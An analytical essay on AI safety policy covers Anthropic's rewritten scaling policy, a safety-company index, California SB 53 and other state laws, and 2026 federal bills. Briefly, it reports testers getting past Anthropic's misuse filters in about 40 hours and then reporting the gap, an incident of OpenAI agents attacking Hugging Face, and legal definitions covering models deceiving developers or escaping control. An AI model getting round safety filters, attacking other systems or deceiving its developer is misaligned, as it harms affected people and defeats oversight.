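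In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the third-level security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the month the standard took effect.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the system of thresholds and required safeguards. The company now lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

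| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe |
| If rivals' models are dangerous | This doesn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be | This can count in favour of going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
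| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic will define each level before it needs it | Anthropic recommends what the industry should be able to show, without fixed lists |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it was ignoring rivals' behaviour to avoid a "race to the bottom", but in 2026 it gave the same reason for making its promises depend on what rivals did.

The change was less sudden than the table suggests. Version 2 already contained an exception, which Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a rival passed a threshold without adequate protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception applied only when Anthropic was reacting to a less careful rival. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to build a dangerous model without adequate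 safeguards, as long as a competitor was close behind.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do. Later that month it strengthened the policy by giving the trust power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had revised the text twice more by July.

### Karnofsky's defence

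Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. He objected mainly that the old policy's later stages were impossible. People generally understood the fourth level to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they were reasonably likely to need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without a pause that might last for years. He thought a company pausing alone in 2026 would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

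He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model was dangerous meant stopping work, staff had a strong reason to conclude that it wasn't. Anthropic's statements from that month give this some support. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the old system. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic left just before the rules began to constrain it. The real obstacle was the next threshold, which required security against governments.

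Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He hopes companies will do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", and that governments will then require them. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Karnofsky concedes that the text does not force a company to make either document any good.

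This approach will identify improvements that are easy for a company to make, and there may be many, but it can't identify measures that work only by slowing the company down. Many people who endorsed scaling policies thought they were getting measures of that second kind.

One commenter under Karnofsky's post objected to his talk of "cautious" and "incautious" developers, arguing that caution depends on what a company does, so a company that speeds up to match a reckless rival is no longer cautious. Karnofsky's best answer is that the leader of a race is in the most credible position to offer a draw, but that depends on the leader making the offer. Seven months later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did call for pacing AI development, which is some evidence in his favour, though it falls short of an agreement.

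### Was it a broken promise?

Hardly any critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and was glad Anthropic dropped it, but thought the company should still be held responsible for breaking its word. Zvi agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to.

The argument was mostly about what people had been told about the policy. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance. In 2023 a critic had complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would actually pause, and Hubinger had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger now said that he had been describing the text, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures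 a worried user that private messages will never be shared, then rewrites the privacy policy and shares them. The first policy did allow for amendments, so Hubinger's reading is defensible. But someone who asks whether a company will *actually* pause is asking about more than the policy's current wording.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, made the more damaging charges that Anthropic and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If the last charge is right, the people who endorsed scaling policies helped waste a chance to get something better than voluntary commitments.

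Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied in unusual detail. Thomas agreed that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, called this poor judgement, and admitted being one of those employees. Thomas also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But Thomas argued that the purpose of a voluntary trial was to make such rules more likely to become law, and that the trial had shown that precise thresholds written years in advance work badly, so it was fortunate that no government had enacted them. That is a real benefit of experimenting first, but it doesn't completely answer Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a government that had not been waiting for the experiment might have chosen a different kind of rule, such as a licence.

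### The Future of Life Institute's index

Reviewers who graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the four had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse its rewrite.

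Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They used evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June, mostly public documents plus a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that five of the nine companies answered the survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

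The method is good for detecting changes to a company's published promises, because anyone can compare the old and new documents, but much worse for judging how safe the company is. The reviewers could not inspect the safeguards, and a company that explains its practices well will look better than one that does the same things but says less about them. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalised companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

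Some of the results were also closer than the letter grades suggest. The Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C, but the company's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary. Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter, and its B− for safety frameworks was the highest among the companies graded. The rewrite of its safety framework, which the institute wants it to reverse, therefore did not lower its overall letter grade. A group that wants to use the index to press companies on their pause commitments should probably ask for a separate grade for those commitments.

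The institute called for a pause in 2023, and several of the reviewers have campaigned for stricter rules. One is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. Readers can't check whether this background affected the grades, because they can't see which reviewer gave which grade. But the finding about pause promises doesn't depend on the panel's neutrality, and Anthropic's own documents confirm it for that company.

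### What early supporters say now

Several supporters have changed their minds about what the policies could achieve. In 2023, Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by spring 2026 it stood near 0%. Hubinger no longer expects the policies to become regulation and sees the new policy as relying on transparency instead. A commenter who had disagreed with Habryka in the original debate wrote that Habryka's view of scaling policies had "aged better than mine".

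Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. He agreed with an outside researcher, known as davidad, that voluntary promises to slow down had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Thomas felt something like grief for the first version of the policy, but thought the new one was clearly better. Karnofsky stands by scaling policies but wishes the first one had seemed less like a unilateral commitment.

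METR, which contributed most to the original idea, was more worried. Chris Painter, its policy director at the time of the rewrite, liked the plan for public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He took the rewrite as further evidence that society was not prepared. Another METR staff member said the organisation's purpose was to keep the world from being taken by surprise, and thought it might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past.

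The strongest defenders of the rewrite work at Anthropic, so they know best how the old policy worked in practice but also have the most reason to defend the new one. They say the politics turned out worse than they had hoped, which is hard to dismiss because the case for scaling policies had always depended on a political forecast. But sceptics had warned from the start that a company would rewrite its promises once they became burdensome. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never had the faintest confidence in the policy. Supporters who blame the political climate still have to explain why a promise that would hold only in a favourable climate was worth endorsing.

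### What the companies delivered

Anthropic's example helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and several governments have since used such documents as a basis for law. Publishing also made it harder to weaken safeguards quietly. Karnofsky says that when someone at Anthropic suggests relaxing a protection, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next report.

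The third-level safeguards against misuse took staff time and drew complaints from customers, because the filters that block dangerous requests blocked harmless ones too. People dispute how well the filters work. In the comments collected under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka guessed that someone could get past them with about ten hours' effort. Thomas pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards didn't yet cover. One of the testers behind that example then said that the team had later got past the biological filters as well, in roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness once they reported it. Forty hours of work will put off a casual user but not a determined group, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

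Anthropic promised far more on security than it achieved. Employees told Habryka that they aimed to withstand government-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. He repeatedly told them that this was unachievable, and Karnofsky now says much the same about any timescale that matters. According to Habryka, people outside the company had relied on the promise. When he argued that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, they disagreed because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Endorsing the policy therefore risked misleading people about Anthropic's security as well as about when it would pause.

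Outside review is the one area where Anthropic has done more than it promised. Version 3.0 of its safety framework requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the report omits so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. Anthropic began seeking reviews before it had to, and METR examined parts of three of its reports in 2026.

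Anthropic mostly kept the promises that took money and staff time and frustrated some customers. It withdrew the one that might have made it lose its place among the leading developers, before that promise had been tested with any model. Karnofsky says that Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. If that is right, the old policy never faced an emergency, and nobody knows whether it would have held.

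## State laws: what was given up, and what followed

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. By then SB 53 required the largest developers in California to publish such a policy and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Safety groups sponsored SB 53, which was weakened considerably before it passed. These laws are therefore the best evidence so far on whether a weak rule leads to stronger ones or takes their place.

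### The bill before SB 53

The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill. In August 2024 legislators amended it after suggestions from Anthropic. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes the main changes. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent one, instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and they no longer filed safety reports under penalty of perjury.

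Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support. Amodei later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because it feared precise testing rules would soon become outdated. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, kept supporting the bill despite the cuts.

The founders of another group, the Transparency Coalition, were less forgiving. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote in *California SB 1047* that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They hoped that legislators would build on the bill if it passed, but feared that legislators would ignore AI in later sessions because they mistakenly believed SB 1047 "took care of all that".

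Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly on the grounds that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That resembles the Transparency Coalition's worry, but Newsom used it to justify having no law. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely opposed the bill for regulating too little. Whatever Newsom's motive, opponents of regulation may borrow the argument that a weak law will breed complacency.

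Wiener's next bill required much less of the industry than SB 1047. In California, at least, this disproved the warning from some disappointed supporters that SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get.

### The laws compared

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (New York, 2025) | RAISE Act as finally agreed | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
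|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down, release none that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a safety plan, release no high-risk models | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped | In an early draft, then dropped | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
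| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, among other harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
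| Penalties | For harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Auditors as well as developers can face penalties |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on critical risks | In an early draft, then dropped | No protection | Protects employees |

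Most of these terms come from CSIS and from California legislative staff's analyses of SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the final New York fine, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) gives the starting date for the Illinois audits.

The largest difference is in liability. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the harm a model did. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish a document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, regardless of how much harm follows. The cheapest model that SB 1047 covered would have cost $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence started at $10 million and rose with the size of the model. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million for every developer.

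### SB 53 in the summer of 2025

SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The bill was eventually weakened, but in July 2025 Wiener accepted amendments from an Assembly committee that strengthened it. They added yearly independent audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, and lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The experts Newsom had commissioned after his veto had also recommended outside assessment. The committee gave developers until 2030 to begin the audits because there were few qualified auditors.

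The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills the full Assembly will debate. It came out on 29 August in a weaker form, San Francisco Public Press reported, and legislators cut it again on 5 September. The official summaries of each version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), show that the audits went first. The September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists what else the bill had lost since July:

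- The attorney general could no longer update by regulation which developers the law covered. A state department would advise the legislature instead.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, including the outside specialists who test models.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They would send the state confidential summaries.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
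- The full set of duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million.
- Developers had to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone died or was injured.

The last change made early warnings much less valuable. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. By the time anyone is hurt, the state has missed its chance to act on the theft. New York's bill, as passed, would have covered incidents that merely gave evidence of increased danger.

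The definitions also matter for AI agents. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An attack like that seems to count as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it causes catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

### Who agreed to the cuts

The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked who was responsible for particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

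We can't tell whether the sponsors offered to drop the audits, traded them for something else or learned of the change afterwards. Newsom's office probably had the most influence, since a second veto would have left the sponsors with nothing after two years of work. When he signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Even after the cuts, the main trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

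Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It also listed improvements it wanted, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, but did not list independent audits. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to update some of the rules. The timing is consistent with Anthropic waiting either to see the final text or for the text to become acceptable.

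Some of the other listed supporters may have been endorsing an earlier version of the bill that still had audits. On 11 September, the day before the Assembly voted, the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The Assembly passed the final text by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

The sponsors celebrated the law. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called it groundbreaking, and Revanur of Encode said she was "incredibly proud" and that California had shown it could lead on safety without stifling progress. Woodside made the narrower claim that transparency rules are "evidence-generating policy" which will help legislators decide what to regulate later. He had already described the bill's purpose as transparency in Encode's press release promoting the earlier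 version, so he got most of what he had said he wanted and doesn't seem to have changed his view to suit the result.

Someone needs to check what companies disclose under the law. Transformer pointed out that without audits the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company had broken its own policy, and the September amendments had reduced the number of insiders the bill protected. In July the bill, which safety groups sponsored, would also have stopped developers from using contracts to gag the outside organisations that assess their risks, but this protection was later removed.

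### Did legislators treat the matter as closed?

Illinois is the best evidence against the Transparency Coalition's fear. Its legislature took California's template and added the independent audits that California had dropped, starting two years earlier than California had planned. CSIS notes that Virginia and Connecticut have also adopted a model of independent verification. So removing audits from SB 53 didn't discredit the idea elsewhere.

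Eleveld and Jaisimha worried that legislators in Sacramento would feel they had already acted, but Illinois had no frontier law. The Illinois case shows that one state's weak law can help another state write a stronger one. It does not show whether a legislature that has passed a weak law will revisit it.

California's record since SB 53 is mixed. In 2026 its Senate voted 31 to 7 for SB 813, a bill to create a state commission on AI safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), opens with a quotation praising audits. An earlier version of the bill was already before the legislature when SB 53 passed, so the Senate was partly continuing earlier work. That September Newsom also signed the law requiring child-safety audits of chatbots. Californian legislators evidently didn't think they had finished with AI, but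 they have yet to restore the audits they removed from SB 53.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 took its final form. The governor and legislators later agreed on a weaker version, which dropped the ban on releasing high-risk models, cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%, and covered the same developers as California's law. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states quickly moved towards the version that had proved acceptable. A Massachusetts bill moved in the same direction. The governor of New York might have demanded similar cuts anyway, but SB 53 gave her and the industry an existing alternative to cite.

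The catastrophe thresholds spread from state to state without much reasoning behind them. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where the figure of 100 deaths had come from. His spokesman later told San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number". California settled on 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill adopted the same figures. An accident that kills 40 people and does $900 million in damage would fall below the threshold in all of these states.

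In New York, however, copying California made this part of the law stricter, because its earlier text had required 100 casualties. New York also followed California by adding loss of control over a model to its list of risks. Lock-in can therefore spread good terms between states as well as bad ones, which is a reason for safety groups to bargain hardest over the first law to pass.

Audits returned in Illinois, where they check whether a company does what it has promised. No state has revived SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to shut a model down, or enacted a ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. Since SB 53 passed, states have added supervision to the basic framework, but nothing that would stop a company from releasing a model.

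California's record is also evidence against holding out for a stronger bill. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no comparably strong bill followed in 2025, even though 62% of Californians had supported SB 1047 in a poll that Astral Codex Ten says both sides helped to word. One state over one year can't show whether the defeat of a strong bill usually leads to another, and no one can know what would have followed if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

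### Company frameworks become law

Paul Christiano predicted in 2023 that company safety policies would make effective regulation more likely. The history of SB 53 supports the part of this prediction about governments, because legislators used the companies' practices much as he had hoped. The bill's July text included a formal finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols. The Assembly committee decided that companies should disclose the capability levels at which they take precautions, citing documents in which Google and OpenAI had described such levels and arguing that the whole industry used them. The committee also took the $100 million revenue threshold from a proposal by Anthropic, though legislators later raised it.

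The law also creates a penalty that voluntary policies couldn't impose. A large developer can now face up to $1 million for breaking its published framework or for making a materially false statement about how it is carrying the framework out. Transformer noted a further possible benefit, that courts may use the published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues over a disaster.

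But Christiano said "effective", and the evidence for that is much weaker. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe what their frameworks must require. When developers materially change a framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. These terms would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause in February 2026, as long as it published its reasons, which it did. Because companies are legally required to keep their promises but can rewrite them, they also have some reason to promise less. Several developers had weakened their pause commitments by mid-2026, but competition explains that at least as well as the law does.

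Company safety frameworks also did not get the stronger bill, SB 1047, passed into law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the time Newsom vetoed it, yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The frameworks therefore seem to have made it easier to pass laws that require companies to have them. Whether they will help pass laws that require particular safeguards depends on how legislators use the disclosures, and the first full year of disclosures is only now ending.

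### The tobacco settlement

Newsom's experts cited the tobacco industry as a warning about secrecy, because cigarette companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Tobacco is also an older example of health advocates splitting over a deal with the companies they were fighting.

In June 1997 a group of state attorneys general and the largest American cigarette companies announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept limited regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the negotiations and thought the deal offered public health gains that lawsuits could not deliver. Other advocates were furious that he had taken part. C.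 Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, led the campaign for tougher terms and opposed giving the companies legal protection.

The settlement needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill raised the price to $516 billion and offered the companies much less protection, so they withdrew their support and paid for a large advertising campaign against it. The bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. That November the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion and accepted some limits on marketing, but not FDA regulation. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company.

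The outcome partly supports both sides. The advocates who refused to bargain kept people's right to sue, and the states still got a great deal of money. Those who wanted to bargain can point out that the country waited eleven more years for the federal regulation that the companies had been prepared to accept. Nobody knows whether Congress would have passed the original deal if every health group had backed it, because senators had their own reasons for changing it and the companies might have fought over the details anyway.

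The comparison shows that an industry's offer can expire, and that the next one may be better in some respects and worse in others. It is less useful for judging how hard AI safety groups should bargain. The cigarette companies negotiated because dozens of states were suing them over a harm that science had established decades earlier, and nobody had comparable leverage over AI developers in 2025.

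The two deals also involved different concessions. Tobacco advocates would have had to give up smokers' existing legal rights, which Congress would have found hard to restore once the companies had paid. SB 53 took away no one's existing right to sue. It did block cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, but California's legislature can repeal that provision at any time. The strongest objection to the tobacco deal therefore has little force against SB 53, though it applies much better to a federal bill that would cancel state laws in exchange for a national standard.

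## The federal bills of 2026: where safety groups drew a line

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It included the outside audits that California had dropped from SB 53, but in exchange states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Most safety groups rejected this trade, and by December the main proposals in Congress no longer included it. The groups' refusal may have caused the change, but so may the summer's AI incidents, public opinion and the November elections.

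### What the June draft offered

A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire an independent verifier every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found these duties broadly similar to those in the state laws, with one large addition: the federal government would license the verifiers, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had complied with the law. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors.

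The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the scheme. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, which was receiving $15 million at the time.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people use one. This would have blocked the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The states would therefore have regained their powers when the federal rules lapsed.

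### Reject it or fix it

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Over 130 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to reject it in a letter described in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The groups argued that only the states were protecting the public from AI. They also denied that companies faced a confusing patchwork of state laws, saying that states had passed few such laws and had deliberately kept them consistent.

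More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). ARI had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state days before the draft appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that turned a floor under state law into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify preempting state laws.

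Charlie Bullock of LawAI took more trouble than anyone to say what would change his mind. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, and also judged that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He had two main reasons for wanting a federal law:

- Dangerous AI may soon require serious regulation that only the federal government has the resources to carry out. Building that expertise takes years, so Congress should start now. Bullock credited Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, with making this point.
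- Federal officials could write detailed rules, which state laws mostly don't allow for. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expected auditors to compete by being undemanding. In California, xAI could comply by publishing a vague framework, whereas the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard.

Bullock objected to the scope of the preemption. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. Bullock thought courts might read "specifically regulating" in a similar way and strike down a child-safety law about chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. He worried even more that the preemption would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became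 harder to deny.

Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. He also warned against doing nothing, because he expected officials to keep improvising without a law. On 12 June, for example, the Trump administration had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

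### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. It was much closer to the swap Bullock had described. The only new duties states could no longer impose on developers would be those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, privacy and consumers.

The bill also included stronger federal powers. According to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace*, companies would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one a company was using only internally.

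But the new text was worse in two respects. It dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers, and its preemption had no end date. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson also objected that the states would lose their powers at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop, and that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model unless the government stepped in.

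A week later, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published a page of praise for the bill, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. In it, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. He had changed his verdict after the sponsors changed the clause he objected to, which is consistent with judging the text on its merits. Leicht thought federal evaluation would quickly build expertise and show the government what companies do internally, and said the bill was "actually worth going for". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, liked that verifiers would compete for work while remaining accountable for results. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for being "light-touch", though its critics disliked it for roughly that reason.

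This press release included several reservations, unlike Wiener's for SB 53, which had none. Nathan Calvin of Encode said important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI had made the same complaint in a statement demanding "critical changes", and the two groups differed mainly over whether to lead with praise. The release quoted the Canary Institute's founder, Daniel Parshall, on how fast the sponsors had worked, but omitted his institute's warning that the preemption could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties.

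Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because of the preemption but offered to help fix it, and later moved to support. Rep. Lori Trahan said in her office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the sponsors had taken the group's criticisms seriously and worked with it to address them. This is the best-documented case of a group refusing and then getting better terms, though a sponsor has an interest in looking responsive.

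### The letter of 16 September

By early September, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was preparing a separate bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection" and warned that it had the chance to legislate only "for now". His argument about timing is reasonable, but it also pushes groups to settle before they have finished bargaining.

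Twenty organisations replied, in effect, with a list of minimum terms. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published on 16 September, they asked that any federal framework meet three conditions:

1. The government, not the companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent audits of advanced models are mandatory.
3. Federal rules are a floor that states can exceed, and Congress does not give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

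The signatories included ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight both signed, months after falling out over OpenAI's ballot measure. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had just backed the FRONTIER Act, which had no binding federal safety standards and would have overridden state laws. Encode had welcomed that bill too. Both groups praised the bill in July and still asked for more in September, which counts against the fear that an endorsement always uses up a group's bargaining power.

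These terms were much weaker than a ban or even a licensing requirement. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo both signed as individuals, and neither had to give up a stronger demand to do so, because the letter's terms were stated as a minimum. But the signatories did not promise to oppose a bill that met only two of the three conditions, so a sponsor could still hope to win some of them over with such a bill.

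SB 53 would have failed the first two conditions, and three of the signatories had sponsored it or belonged to the same network as a sponsor. They were asking more of Congress than they had asked of California. ARI had already made that distinction in 2025, and it matters more with preemption, because a weak state law leaves other states free to pass stronger ones.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Anthropic's proposal failed to meet at least two of the coalition's conditions.

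Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger also had to involve over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards.

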